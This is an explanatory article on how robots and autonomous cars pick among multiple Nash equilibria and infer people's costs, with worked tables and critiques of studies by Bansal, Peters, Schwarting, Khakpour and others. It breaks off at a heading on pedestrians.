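The robot first samples seven plans for each arm, ignoring the other arm. It uses a rapidly-exploring random tree, a standard planner that grows branching paths at random until one reaches the goal. Each agent can also stay still, which makes eight plans per agent and 64 combinations. The robot simulates every combination and records each agent's cost in a table. An agent's cost is the time its plan takes, or infinity if the arms collide.

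A smaller table with invented numbers shows the next steps. Each agent has three ways to reach its goal, and staying still has a cost of 12 seconds. Each entry lists the person's cost first.

| | Robot direct | Robot curved | Robot wide | Robot stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person direct** | collision | **3, 6** | collision | 3, 12 |
| **Person curved** | **5, 4** | 5, 6 | collision | 5, 12 |
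| **Person wide** | collision | collision | **7, 8** | 7, 12 |
| **Person stays** | 12, 4 | 12, 6 | 12, 8 | 12, 12 |

The robot finds the equilibria as in the doorway table, by checking whether the person could do better in the same column or the robot in the same row. The (5, 6) cell fails because the person could finish in 3 seconds by switching to the direct path. Only the three cells in bold pass. In the (7, 8) cell, both arms swing wide, and neither can switch to a faster path without hitting the other.

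The robot then drops any equilibrium that is worse for both agents than another. Both do better at (3, 6) than at (7, 8), so it drops (7, 8). The remaining two are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for both agents. The person finishes sooner in one and the robot in the other, and nothing in the table favors either equilibrium.

At least one equilibrium exists whenever the robot can reach its goal. In this equilibrium, the robot follows its fastest plan and the person follows the fastest plan that avoids the robot. The robot cannot improve on its plan, and the person could only go faster by colliding.

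Since the robot checks every alternative in the table, it finds all the equilibria among the sampled plans, whereas Peters and colleagues' robot finds only those its seeds reach. Bansal and colleagues' robot can still miss a good path that the planner never sampled. One of their conference reviewers also pointed out that the plans do not include waiting and then going. The robot can only wait by choosing to stay still and then planning again.

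The table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With eight plans each, three agents need 512 simulations and five need 32,768. Bansal and colleagues argue that a robot usually has to consider only a few people nearby, but they tested the method with two agents.

### A social norm multiplied by a personality

To choose between the remaining equilibria, the robot multiplies two probabilities:

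$$p(k) \propto p_{\text{norm}}(k)\; p_{\text{pers}}(k).$$

The first comes from a social norm that the designers write down beforehand. Bansal and colleagues use

$$p_{\text{norm}}(k) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda_n \min_i c_i(k)\big),$$

where $c_i(k)$ is agent $i$'s cost in equilibrium $k$. The robot looks at whoever finishes sooner in each equilibrium and prefers the one where that time is shortest. In effect, the agent with the quickest clear path goes first. In the table, the shortest times are 3 seconds if the person takes the direct path and 4 if the robot does, so the norm favours the person.

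The norm supplies the term $p(k \mid \theta)$ in the joint posterior, so here the designers choose that term instead of letting the solver's seeds determine it.

The second probability is for people who ignore the norm. A selfish person may expect the robot to yield even when the robot is closer. Bansal and colleagues use two personality types: one selects equilibria in which the person's cost is lower than the robot's, and the other selects those in which the robot's is lower. Write $m$ for the type. The robot infers it in three steps:

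1. It compares the movement so far, $H$, with each equilibrium $j$ that it computed at the start: $p(j \mid H) \propto \exp(-\lambda_\alpha\, d(j, H))$, where $d$ is the distance between the two trajectories.
2. It adds up these probabilities for each type: $p(m \mid H) = \sum_j p(m \mid j)\, p(j \mid H)$. Each equilibrium belongs to one type, so $p(m \mid j)$ is 1 or 0.
3. It spreads each type's probability evenly over the current equilibria of that type: $p_{\text{pers}}(k) = \sum_m p(k \mid m)\, p(m \mid H)$.

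The robot needs to infer a personality type because it computes a new table each time it replans. All the new equilibria start from the present state, so past movement cannot help the robot distinguish between them. The robot uses the personality type to apply what it learned from the old table to the new one.

Suppose the movement so far is at a distance of 0.30 from "person direct" and 0.15 from "robot direct". With $\lambda_\alpha = 10$, the value in the experiments, the fits are $e^{-3} = 0.050$ for "person direct" and $e^{-1.5} = 0.223$ for "robot direct", so the robot gives the robot-favouring type a probability of 0.82. If $\lambda_n$ were 1, the probability of "person direct" under the norm would be 0.73. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and normalising gives 0.62 for "robot direct" and 0.38 for "person direct", so the robot takes the direct path.

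The actual value of $\lambda_n$ was 50, which makes the norm much harder to overrule. If costs are in seconds, a difference of one second multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$. The two distances would then have to differ by more than 5, instead of 0.15, before personality changed the decision. So how far the robot adapts to an individual depends heavily on two numbers the designers set by hand.

The history $H$ also contains the states of both arms, so the formula as written counts the robot's own movement as evidence for whichever equilibrium the robot has been following. This could make the robot slow to detect that the person expects a different one.

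The formulas assume that personality stays fixed during an interaction. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) makes the same assumption about a person's strategy in a game of hide-and-seek. In that game, the robot steers the person towards places where the candidate strategies call for different moves, because it learns little elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues' robot chooses the most probable equilibrium and learns from whatever follows, without seeking out such moments.

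### Where a norm could come from

An expert chose the table norm, but a designer could also estimate a norm from behaviour, most simply by counting how often each equilibrium occurs. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the signals that vehicles display to people outside, gives two equilibria probabilities $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ and takes $\delta$ from their proportions in the data. This single proportion stays the same no matter who is closer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a more general version, a salience function that scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out. The scores can serve as a probability distribution. The table norm is one such function, in which speed makes an equilibrium stand out.

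Some evidence suggests that people let the better-placed party go first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, collected 3,456 crossings from 96 people. In each crossing, one person controlled the speed of a pedestrian on a screen and another controlled a vehicle. The first to pass earned a bonus, players lost points for changing speed, and both were heavily penalized for a collision. A player with a head start in position or speed was more likely to pass first.

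However, the effect was moderate, with an association with the outcome of 0.25 for starting position and 0.18 for starting speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prior as steep as $e^{50}$ per second would be far too confident for these players. The vehicle also tended to go first when the starting conditions were equal. The vehicle's player lost 100 points in a collision and the pedestrian's player lost 150, so the players may have been giving way to whoever had less to lose. The table norm depends only on time, so it would not capture this.

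Yang and colleagues also built artificial players from a language model's decisions. Versions without a rule about relative advantage scored worse against copies of themselves, because two identical players need some difference to decide who goes first. A norm provides that difference if both players follow it.

### Tests with simulated people

Bansal and colleagues compared their robot, Bayes-Nash, with three others:

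- The *defensive* robot chooses the plan whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the small table, every moving plan collides with something, so this robot stays still.
- The *selfish* robot chooses the equilibrium with the lowest cost for itself.
- The *norm-following* robot uses the norm without inferring personality.

The simulated people behaved in the same three ways. Each robot completed 30 trials, each with a random type of person and random object positions. The measure of safety was the number of *safety stops*, when the simulation halted the arms to prevent an imminent collision.

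The defensive robot had the fewest stops but took the longest. The selfish robot was much faster but had the most stops. The Bayes-Nash robot was marginally faster than the selfish robot and had fewer stops than the selfish or norm-following robots. According to the paper's abstract, it had less than half as many collisions as the best baseline.

These conditions suited Bayes-Nash. The selfish and norm-following people chose from the same kind of equilibria the robot computed, and their behaviour never changed between trials. The stops also carried no time penalty, so a robot could appear fast while repeatedly getting in the other arm's way.

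### Tests with real people

In the first pilot, four people controlled simulated arms with gamepads and could not speak to each other. One acted naturally throughout. The others acted naturally in their first trial and then played a selfish or defensive role. The natural player took about as long in total with a selfish partner as with a defensive one, although defensive partners took longer to finish their own part. Bansal and colleagues found similar trends when Bayes-Nash worked with simulated selfish and defensive partners, and concluded that it adapts much as a person does. The similarity is weak evidence for that conclusion, since many ways of adapting could produce the same trends.

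In the second pilot, six participants each completed six trials with each of the defensive, selfish and Bayes-Nash robots, for a total of 36 trials per robot. Participants knew that they might meet different robots but not what the types were. The researchers varied the order of the robots between participants and kept the object positions the same.

The researchers expected the Bayes-Nash robot to have fewer collisions than the selfish robot and to finish faster than the defensive one. It did finish faster, taking about as long as the selfish robot and as two people acting naturally, while the defensive robot took 36.2% longer than the selfish one. Contrary to the collision prediction, Bayes-Nash had the most safety stops of the three robots. The selfish and defensive robots had similarly few, and pairs of people had the fewest.

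Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned the habits of the robots that behaved predictably. A person who has seen the selfish robot go straight for its object a few times can wait. Over the six trials, stops became less frequent with the selfish and defensive robots, while with Bayes-Nash they rose at first and then levelled off, which fits this explanation. Keeping the objects in the same places would have made a fixed robot even easier to learn. The simulated people could not learn, which may be why the selfish robot did so badly with them.

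Their other explanation is that the robot acted faster than a person with a gamepad could, even though both arms had the same maximum velocity. This would help explain why people learned to wait for the selfish robot. It accounts less directly for the stops with Bayes-Nash, unless the robot was also changing its plan faster than people could respond. A study with new object positions in every trial and a slower robot could test both explanations.

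The person and the robot may also never have settled on an equilibrium. One of Bansal and colleagues' reviewers asked whether they have to, given that both can adapt. If the person starts to yield just as the robot concludes that it should yield, each is responding to what the other was doing a moment earlier. Another reviewer noted that repeated games have many more equilibria, including taking turns. The robot's payoff table covers a single encounter, so it cannot represent an agreement to alternate. If people adapt to the robot over many encounters, the robot needs a model of how they learn.

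The sample was too small for significance tests, as the authors acknowledge. Suppose we recorded whether Bayes-Nash or the selfish robot caused more stops for each participant. If the robots were equal, a split of five to one or more extreme would still occur 22% of the time, and a unanimous result 3% of the time. The extra stops are therefore a reason to doubt that the simulated advantage carries over to people, but they don't show that Bayes-Nash is less safe. The defensive robot's slowness is more credible because it also appeared in simulation and follows from how that robot chooses its plans.

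### Personality inside the cost

Bansal and colleagues' selfish person has the same costs as everyone else and differs only in who they expect to go first. A robot could instead treat selfishness as part of the objective. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, do this with *social value orientation* (SVO), a psychological measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome compared with their own. In terms of costs, a person with orientation $\varphi$ minimises

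$$J^H_\varphi = \cos(\varphi)\, c_H + \sin(\varphi)\, c_R.$$

An egoistic person has $\varphi = 0°$ and ignores the robot's cost. A prosocial person (45°) weighs both costs equally, and an altruistic person (90°) considers only the robot's cost. A competitive person (−45°) gains from the robot's losses.

Schwarting and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous car that wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. They predict that an egoistic driver will continue and a prosocial one will brake. Some invented costs, in seconds lost and with the driver's first, show where the prediction comes from and what it leaves out:

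| | Robot turns | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver continues** | 50, 50 | 0, 6 |
| **Driver brakes** | 2, 0 | 4, 8 |

An egoistic driver prefers continuing while the robot waits, at a cost to the driver of 0, to braking while the robot turns, at a cost of 2. A prosocial driver adds the robot's cost to their own and prefers braking, which has a total cost of 2, compared with 6 for continuing. The preference switches at about 18°.

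But both arrangements are equilibria for prosocial and egoistic drivers alike. If the robot is going to wait anyway, a prosocial driver who brakes only delays everybody. If the robot is already turning, an egoistic driver still has to brake or crash. SVO determines which equilibrium the driver prefers, but the driver may end up in the other one. In Bansal and colleagues' model, the driver's costs stay the same and the personality type directly determines the equilibrium. A driver who expects to go first continues, and one who expects to yield brakes.

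The models can also predict different next actions for the same driver. Suppose a driver brakes at this junction and then reaches another, where braking would delay them by 8 seconds and save the robot only 3. A driver at 45° would rather continue, because the robot would gain less time than the driver would lose, but a driver of Bansal and colleagues' robot-favouring type would brake again. Observing people at both kinds of junction would show which model describes them better.

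Schwarting and colleagues tested their model on 92 merges recorded on a Californian highway. They compared the squared error of its predicted positions with that of a baseline in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the error by 5%. Giving each driver the best constant orientation reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the orientation during the merge reduced it by 25%.

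The last improvement suggests that something changes during a merge, but it may not be the driver's regard for others. In one example, the method rates a driver in the main lane as egoistic at 2 seconds, more prosocial at 5 seconds as the driver opens a gap, and egoistic again once the other car has merged. A driver with constant preferences might have behaved the same way after accepting that the other car was going first. The method solves for one local equilibrium, so it can only account for such a change by adjusting $\varphi$. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. This could be because their lane was ending, even if their personalities were no different.

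SVO also requires the designers to separate the person's costs from the other party's. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) argues that some cost terms cannot be separated this way, since avoiding a collision benefits both drivers.

A robot could infer both a person's social value orientation (SVO) and the equilibrium they expect. In the thesis *Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Seferlis (2023) treats drivers' unknown intentions and the presence of several equally admissible equilibria as separate sources of uncertainty. Seferlis estimates the SVO of simulated drivers at merges and junctions. The next case uses recordings of real highway traffic, and only the drivers' costs are unknown.

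## Highway traffic: estimating drivers' costs when one equilibrium is assumed

The driver of a car edging towards the left lane of a busy highway may be in a hurry, or may dislike being close to the lorry in front. A hurried driver will probably speed up after changing lanes, and the other may not. In 2023, Peters and colleagues published a method for estimating such preferences from noisy measurements of several cars' movement. The method treats the drivers' costs as unknown and assumes that everybody is following one equilibrium, without considering other equilibria that the same costs would allow. Their 2020 method for crossing pedestrians made the reverse assumptions.

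All the highway traffic in these experiments is simulated. The recordings of real drivers come from city intersections.

### Costs that make the movement an equilibrium

Each car has the same dynamics as the unicycle in the crossing game. A driver's cost at each time step is a weighted sum of five terms, which penalize distance from the goal (only near the end), closeness to other cars, speed, turning and acceleration. On the highway, a penalty for deviating from the preferred lane or speed replaces the goal term. The unknown parameters $\theta$ are the weights.

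The method looks for the weights that make the measurements most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood:

$$\max_{\theta,\,x,\,u}\; p(y \mid x, u) \quad \text{subject to } (x, u) \text{ being a Nash equilibrium of the game with costs } \theta .$$

Here $y$ contains the measurements, $x$ the cars' true states, and $u$ their turning rates and accelerations. In terms of the joint posterior, this gives a point estimate of $\theta$, the value that maximizes the likelihood for a single $k$, with no prior.

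The equilibrium is *open-loop*, meaning that each driver chooses a whole sequence of controls at the start. The pedestrians in the crossing game instead followed rules for reacting to one another. Open-loop equilibria are easier to compute, and a robot can partly make up for the missing reactions by replanning every few moments.

### The conditions for two drivers

In practice, Peters and colleagues look for a local equilibrium. Since no small change then lowers a driver's cost, the slope of that cost must be zero in every direction the car can move. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions turn this into equations. For drivers $i = 1, 2$ and every time step $t$, they are

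$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_{x_t} g^i_t(x_t, u_t; \theta^i) + \lambda^i_{t-1} - A_t^\top \lambda^i_t &= 0, \\
\nabla_{u^i_t} g^i_t(x_t, u_t; \theta^i) - B_t^{i\top} \lambda^i_t &= 0, \\
x_{t+1} - f(x_t, u^1_t, u^2_t) &= 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The function $g^i_t$ is driver $i$'s cost at time $t$, and $f$ gives the next state of both cars. $A_t$ and $B^i_t$ are the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state and to driver $i$'s controls. Each entry of the vector $\lambda^i_t$, called the *costate*, is the rate at which driver $i$'s later cost would fall if the matching coordinate of the next state increased slightly.

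Under the equation for the controls, a driver brakes until braking slightly harder would add as much to the present cost of effort as it would take off later costs. The equation for the states is used to work backwards in time from those later costs, so a tight gap five seconds ahead affects braking now. Each driver has separate costates because the same gap may matter much more to one driver than to the other. But both drivers' equations include both cars' positions, through the cost of closeness, so the two drivers' problems must be solved together.

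To estimate the costs, the method treats everything in these equations as unknown. If the measurement noise is Gaussian, it solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,x,\,u,\,\lambda}\; \sum_{t=1}^{\tilde T} \big(y_t - h(x_t)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(y_t - h(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to } G(x, u, \lambda; \theta) = 0 \text{ up to time } T .$$

$G$ collects the left-hand sides of the KKT conditions, $h(x_t)$ is the measurement that state $x_t$ would produce without noise, and $\Sigma$ describes the noise. The sum stops at the present, $\tilde T$, because later states have not been measured yet, but the KKT conditions continue to the end of the encounter, $T$. A solution therefore contains the weights, an estimate of where the cars have been, and a prediction of where they will go. For two cars and 25 time steps, there are about 700 unknowns, only ten of which are weights.

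Without a further restriction, the solver could set all the weights to zero. Every trajectory would then have the same cost, so every one would be an equilibrium. A worked example prevents this by keeping each weight above a small positive number and making the weights add up to 1.

### Fixing the trajectory before estimating the costs

Peters and colleagues compare their method with an older one, which Rothfuß and colleagues proposed in 2017. It fixes the trajectory at its observed values $\tilde x$ and $\tilde u$, and then looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions:

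$$\min_{\theta,\,\lambda}\; \lVert G(\tilde x, \tilde u, \lambda; \theta) \rVert^2 .$$

The *KKT residual* is what remains of $G$. Fixing the movement makes $G$ linear in the weights and costates. The problem then has no false minima, splits into one small problem per driver, and takes less time to solve.

The drawback is that errors in the trajectory directly affect the estimated weights. Suppose a car's acceleration is calculated from three positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, each with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The result has a standard deviation of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car's maximum braking deceleration. Peters and colleagues added a smoothing step to the older method to reduce such errors, but the method cannot correct the trajectory once it starts estimating the weights.

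The residual method also has to treat the encounter as ending at the last measurement. In one simulation, a car turns left early to avoid another car that it will meet later. The joint method's solution includes that later meeting, so it attributes the turn to a modest dislike of being close to the other car. The residual method can explain the turn only by an extreme dislike, so it predicts that the cars will rush away from each other.

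### Results with simulated cars

In the first experiment, two cars crossed paths. The experiment used 880 simulated sets of measurements, 40 at each of 22 noise levels, and each set covered 25 seconds. Both methods were run on the complete measurements and again without the cars' speeds.

With complete measurements, 104 of the residual method's 880 estimates gave a game that the solver could not solve, and without speed measurements the number rose to 218. The joint method had no such failures. Its estimates were also more accurate at higher noise levels, and losing the speed measurements made little difference to them. Without noise, both methods recovered the weights reliably.

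In another test, the methods were given between 5 and 15 of 25 time steps and predicted the next 10. The joint method predicted better with 5 steps than the residual method did with 15.

The highway experiment had five cars, each with a preferred lane and speed. In *Cost Inference in Smooth Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, a shorter account of the work, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues show results for average position errors of up to about 9 centimetres. The plotted road is about 3 metres wide and 18 metres long, barely enough for four real cars end to end, so this noise is larger relative to the gaps between cars than it would be on a real highway. The joint method again estimated the weights and predicted positions more accurately.

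The error in the weights is one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors. This error can be small even when an estimate is seriously wrong. If the true weights are 10 for speed and 1 for closeness, an estimate of 10 and 0.1 has an error of only 0.004, although it understates the driver's aversion to closeness by a factor of ten. Errors in predicted position are more informative. In the highway experiment, removing the speed measurements barely changed the residual method's error in the weights but had a large effect on its predictions.

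Finally, the joint method estimated costs while the five cars were still driving, using the last 5 seconds of measurements, and predicted the next 10 seconds. The paper presents this as a demonstration and gives no error statistics.

The simulated drivers follow the model that the method assumes, as the simulated pedestrians did in the 2020 tests. The experiments therefore show how well the method works with noise and missing measurements, but not whether the model matches how people drive.

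### LUCIDGames: a filter over costs

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), in *LUCIDGames*, estimate drivers' costs during an encounter by a different route. They represent the robot's belief about $\theta$ as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and a covariance, and update it with an unscented Kalman filter. This filter places a few guesses for $\theta$ around the mean, solves one game for each guess, and compares the predicted states with the next measurement $x_t$:

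$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(x_t - \bar x_t), \qquad K = S P^{-1}.$$

Here $\bar x_t$ is the average prediction, $P$ is the spread of the predictions, and $S$ describes how the predictions vary with the guesses. Suppose the mean estimate of a driver's preferred speed is 30 metres per second, and that guesses of 28 and 32 lead to predicted speeds of 27.6 and 28.4 for the next moment. The average prediction is 28, and the robot measures 28.2. Raising the guess by 4 raises the prediction by 0.8, so, ignoring measurement noise, the 0.2 difference between the measured and predicted speeds raises the estimate from 30 to 31.

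The usual version of the filter needs $2q + 1$ guesses for $q$ unknown parameters, so two other drivers with three unknown weights each would require solving 13 games per update. With three players, Le Cleac'h and colleagues could update the estimate and the plan 40 times per second. In their simulations, the prediction error quickly fell to that of a predictor given the true costs.

Unlike the 2023 method, LUCIDGames measures its uncertainty. The planner draws an ellipse around the trajectories predicted from the different guesses and keeps the robot's car out of it. In one example, another driver may cut in or yield before an obstacle. The robot's car first slows down to avoid a zone that covers both possibilities, and the planner then narrows the zone when the driver's behaviour suggests cutting in.

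The filter solves one game per guess of the driver's costs and keeps one solution, so it can represent "cut in" and "yield" together only if they result from different costs, not if the same costs allow both. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora warn in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022) that the filter's single-peaked belief needs extra care when there are several equilibria. Le Cleac'h and colleagues mention that a mixture of Gaussians could replace the single peak. This would allow several clusters of costs, but each guess would still lead to one equilibrium.

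They also assume that the other drivers know everybody's costs, because otherwise the robot would have to "estimate the estimates" of others. LUCIDGames still performed well when the simulated drivers' knowledge of one another was noisy. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) addresses the harder problem of estimating those estimates. Peters and colleagues did not test their 2023 method against LUCIDGames because they thought the two were too different for the results to be easy to interpret.

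### Differentiating through the game solver

Liu and colleagues wanted a robot to estimate costs while driving and also to respect hard limits, such as a minimum distance between cars. Each limit adds a condition to the KKT equations:

$$0 \le s(x, u) \;\perp\; \lambda_s \ge 0 .$$

The function $s$ measures how much room the cars have beyond the minimum distance, and $\lambda_s$ measures how strongly that limit affects the drivers' plans. The symbol $\perp$ means that at least one of the two must be zero, so the limit can affect the plans only when the cars are exactly at the minimum distance.

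An estimation problem that contains such either-or conditions is hard to solve, so Liu and colleagues separate finding the equilibrium from estimating $\theta$. A standard solver finds the equilibrium for the current estimate of $\theta$. The robot then calculates how that equilibrium would change if $\theta$ changed slightly, and adjusts its estimate to bring the predicted movement closer to the measurements.

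The calculation does not require solving the game again. Write $z^*$ for the solution, which contains the states, controls and multipliers, and $F(z^*, \theta) = 0$ for the equations that hold there. When $\theta$ changes, $z^*$ has to change in a way that keeps $F$ at zero, which gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}.$$

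In a simple example, a driver who prefers speed $\theta$ is behind a car doing 24 metres per second and chooses the speed $v$ that minimises $(v - \theta)^2 + (v - 24)^2$. This cost is lowest when $v = (\theta + 24)/2$, so raising $\theta$ by 1 raises $v$ by 0.5. If the current estimate is $\theta = 30$, the robot predicts a speed of 27, but it measures 28. The squared error falls at a rate of 1 as $\theta$ increases, so a step of size 0.5 moves the estimate to 30.5. Further steps bring it to 32, where the prediction is correct.

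Because every part of the calculation is differentiable, designers can also train a neural network together with the solver. Liu's (2023) master's thesis, *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives*, uses such a network to produce the initial guess.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a robot that follows another robot to an unknown goal. With a planner that assumed constant velocity, the tracker kept chasing the target and the two never settled. With the new method, the tracker inferred where the target was going and stopped nearby. In the second test, a car merged from a ramp among drivers whose preferred lanes and speeds were unknown, with 100 trials each for three, five and seven cars. In both tests, the method performed nearly as well as a planner that was given everyone's costs, and better than planners based on constant velocity or on other game-theoretic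 methods.

In the hardware tests, one wheeled Jackal robot tracked another, and then a Jackal tracked a person. The tracking robot could plan in real time in both tests. The test with a person is encouraging, but it was a demonstration with a simple task, since working out where someone is walking is easier than working out why a driver has slowed down beside a ramp.

### How a wrong passing order becomes a wrong preference

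All of these methods except the residual one solve a game to estimate the weights, and the starting point affects which equilibrium the solver returns, as in the crossing game. In the 2023 method, the unknown weights multiply the unknown states, so the estimation problem has several local solutions even when the costs are quadratic and the dynamics are linear. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on the starting values, and they start from the smoothed measurements.

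Starting the solver from the measurements works well for a finished encounter, because the measurements show who went first and so place the solver near the right equilibrium. The residual method takes the order directly from the data, although it still has to solve a game to make predictions. Halfway through a merge, however, the measurements may not yet show the order.

Suppose that a driver who is letting a merging car in travels 3 metres per second below their preferred speed, and that a driver who means to stay ahead travels 2 above it. These numbers are invented. The robot measures 27 metres per second:

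| Equilibrium the solver starts near | Estimated preferred speed | Error in fitting the measurement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car goes first | 30 | 0 | The driver makes room, then returns to 30 |
| Merging car goes second | 25 | 0 | The driver stays ahead, then slows to 25 |

Both explanations fit perfectly, so the quality of the fit doesn't show which is correct. If the driver is yielding, a solver that starts near the wrong equilibrium gets both the driver's preference and the passing order wrong.

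A second later, the yielding driver has slowed to 25. A robot that still assumes the driver is staying ahead lowers its estimate of the preferred speed to 23. The driver's preferences seem to change, much as the highway driver in Schwarting and colleagues' example seemed to become more prosocial during a merge. The mistake would be slow to show up in LUCIDGames, which models $\theta$ as drifting slightly over time and can absorb some of the change.

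Differentiating through the solver does not fix this problem, because the derivative describes how the current equilibrium shifts with $\theta$ and contains no information about an equilibrium in which the cars pass in the other order. A designer could run the estimator from several starting points, as in the 2020 crossing method, but in this example the two resulting explanations would fit equally well. The robot would have to keep both, as the methods that learn full distributions do.

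The shorter account of the highway experiment describes each equilibrium as a possible "mode of interaction" and cites the 2020 work on inferring which equilibrium people follow. But Peters and colleagues treat the starting values as a numerical matter and do not test what happens when the estimator starts from the wrong passing order.

Recent theoretical work makes the assumption explicit. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) assumes that the demonstrations follow one particular equilibrium, and notes that the same costs may allow other equilibria. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) recovers costs when the equilibrium strategies are given, and leaves for future work the question of when those costs are unique.

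### Starting from a demonstration

In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) start their solver from a demonstrated trajectory, which largely determines the equilibrium it finds. A neural network estimates the cost weights from the agents' recent movement and a map. The solver then searches for strategies that have a low cost and stay close to a reference strategy, especially when agents are near each other. They prove that each simplified game along the way has a unique solution of the kind they seek, though the original game may still have several.

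The table compares the framework with the 2023 method and with a planner that assumes constant velocity. It gives the average distance from the true trajectories over 50 trials, with the number of collisions in brackets.

| | Two agents swapping places | Five cars merging | Twenty agents swapping places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Niu and colleagues | 0.13 m (0) | 11.03 m (0) | 18.63 m (4) |
| Peters and colleagues | 0.12 m (0) | 16.09 m (3) | 32.44 m (15) |
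| Constant velocity | 0.12 m (0) | 15.26 m (6) | 28.92 m (12) |

The methods are equally accurate with two agents, but the new framework is more accurate in the larger groups. The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from choosing a better equilibrium, because the methods also differ in their costs and strategies. The demonstrations also came from simulation. The reported errors in the cost weights are hard to interpret because the paper defines them by the cosine measure, which cannot exceed 2, but reports values as high as 6.51.

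Liu, Niu and colleagues also ran their framework on two small robots that shared a space with a person. Planning took 35 milliseconds per step. The robots had learned their strategies beforehand from people steering with joysticks.

### Costs estimated from real drivers

The best evidence about real drivers comes from *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study used video recordings from four intersections in Washington, D.C., to estimate ten parameters for each of 819 vehicles, including how long the driver takes to notice what others do. Its method proposes parameters, solves the game, and compares the result with the recorded movement.

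According to the paper, the parameters and the starting point affect which passing order the solver reaches. In the initial guess, every simulated driver heads for their destination at their estimated preferred speed and ignores everybody else, so changing a preferred speed can change who arrives first. The calibration could therefore reproduce a recorded passing order by giving a driver the wrong preferred speed, although the recordings usually cover the whole crossing, which limits how wrong the speed can be.

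Khakpour and colleagues checked eight pairs in which one vehicle waited for a gap, all from 96 vehicles left out of the calibration. The game predicted the right order in seven of the pairs. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to almost 100%.

The study also shows how little a good fit reveals. The authors compared the game with a version in which drivers do not expect others to react to them, and with one in which all drivers minimise a shared cost. After calibration, the three versions reproduced the recorded trajectories with average errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres. The differences were clearer when the models had to predict the 96 new vehicles from their starting states and routes:

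| Model | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Game between self-interested drivers | 7.42 m |
| Drivers who expect no reaction | 7.79 m |
| Drivers who share one cost | 7.91 m |
| Single-driver inverse reinforcement learning | 8.03 m |
| SUMO, a standard traffic simulator | 11.69 m |

In a larger cross-validation, the game model had a lower prediction error than a model in which drivers expect no reaction, by 0.47 metres for vehicles with others nearby and 0.07 metres for the rest. This supports the idea that drivers anticipate one another. The improvement is small compared with the total error, most of which comes from mispredicting when the vehicles move. The recordings did not include the traffic lights.

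One of the ten parameters is the weight a driver puts on avoiding vehicles that cross their path. For 71% of the drivers tested, changing this weight made almost no difference to the fit, because the recorded vehicles rarely came close enough for it to matter. But when Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 closer encounters, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. They recommend choosing the weight to meet safety targets, and hope to estimate it from recordings of such encounters.

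## Two firms and one market: when data cannot separate costs from strategies

Khakpour and colleagues could improve their estimate of how much drivers mind a near miss by recording closer encounters. But more data of the same kind cannot help when two explanations predict exactly the same observations. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if, given unlimited data, only one value of it could have produced the observed pattern.

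Economists have studied this problem formally, often using models of firms deciding whether to enter a market. As Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, researchers use these models to infer firms' profits from which firms are in the market, much as a robot infers a person's costs from their movement.

### Two explanations for the same markets

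Suppose firms A and B each decide whether to open a shop in a town. A firm earns 3 if it enters alone, loses 1 if both enter, and gets 0 if it stays out. These are payoffs, or costs with the sign reversed, so each firm wants a higher number. A's payoff comes first:

| | B enters | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | −1, −1 | **3, 0** |
| **A stays out** | **0, 3** | 0, 0 |

The two cells in bold are Nash equilibria, as in the doorway game. In a third equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 3/4, but then both would enter in 56% of towns.

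A researcher looks at thousands of towns and finds A alone in 70% of them and B alone in 30%. No town has both firms or neither. Two explanations fit:

- **Equal payoffs.** Every town has the payoffs in the table. Something that doesn't affect profits, such as which firm announced its plans first, leads to "A enters" in 70% of towns and "B enters" in the rest.
- **Unequal payoffs.** In 70% of towns, entering costs B an extra 4, so B would lose 1 even if it were alone. In the other 30%, A has this disadvantage. Each town has one equilibrium, in which the only firm that can make a profit enters.

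Both explanations predict a 70/30 split, so observing more towns would not favour either one. Because their likelihoods are equal, the ratio of their probabilities in the joint posterior stays the same as in the prior.

If a regulator barred A from every town, B would enter all of them with equal payoffs, but only the 30% where it already has a shop with unequal payoffs.

### A pedestrian who always waits

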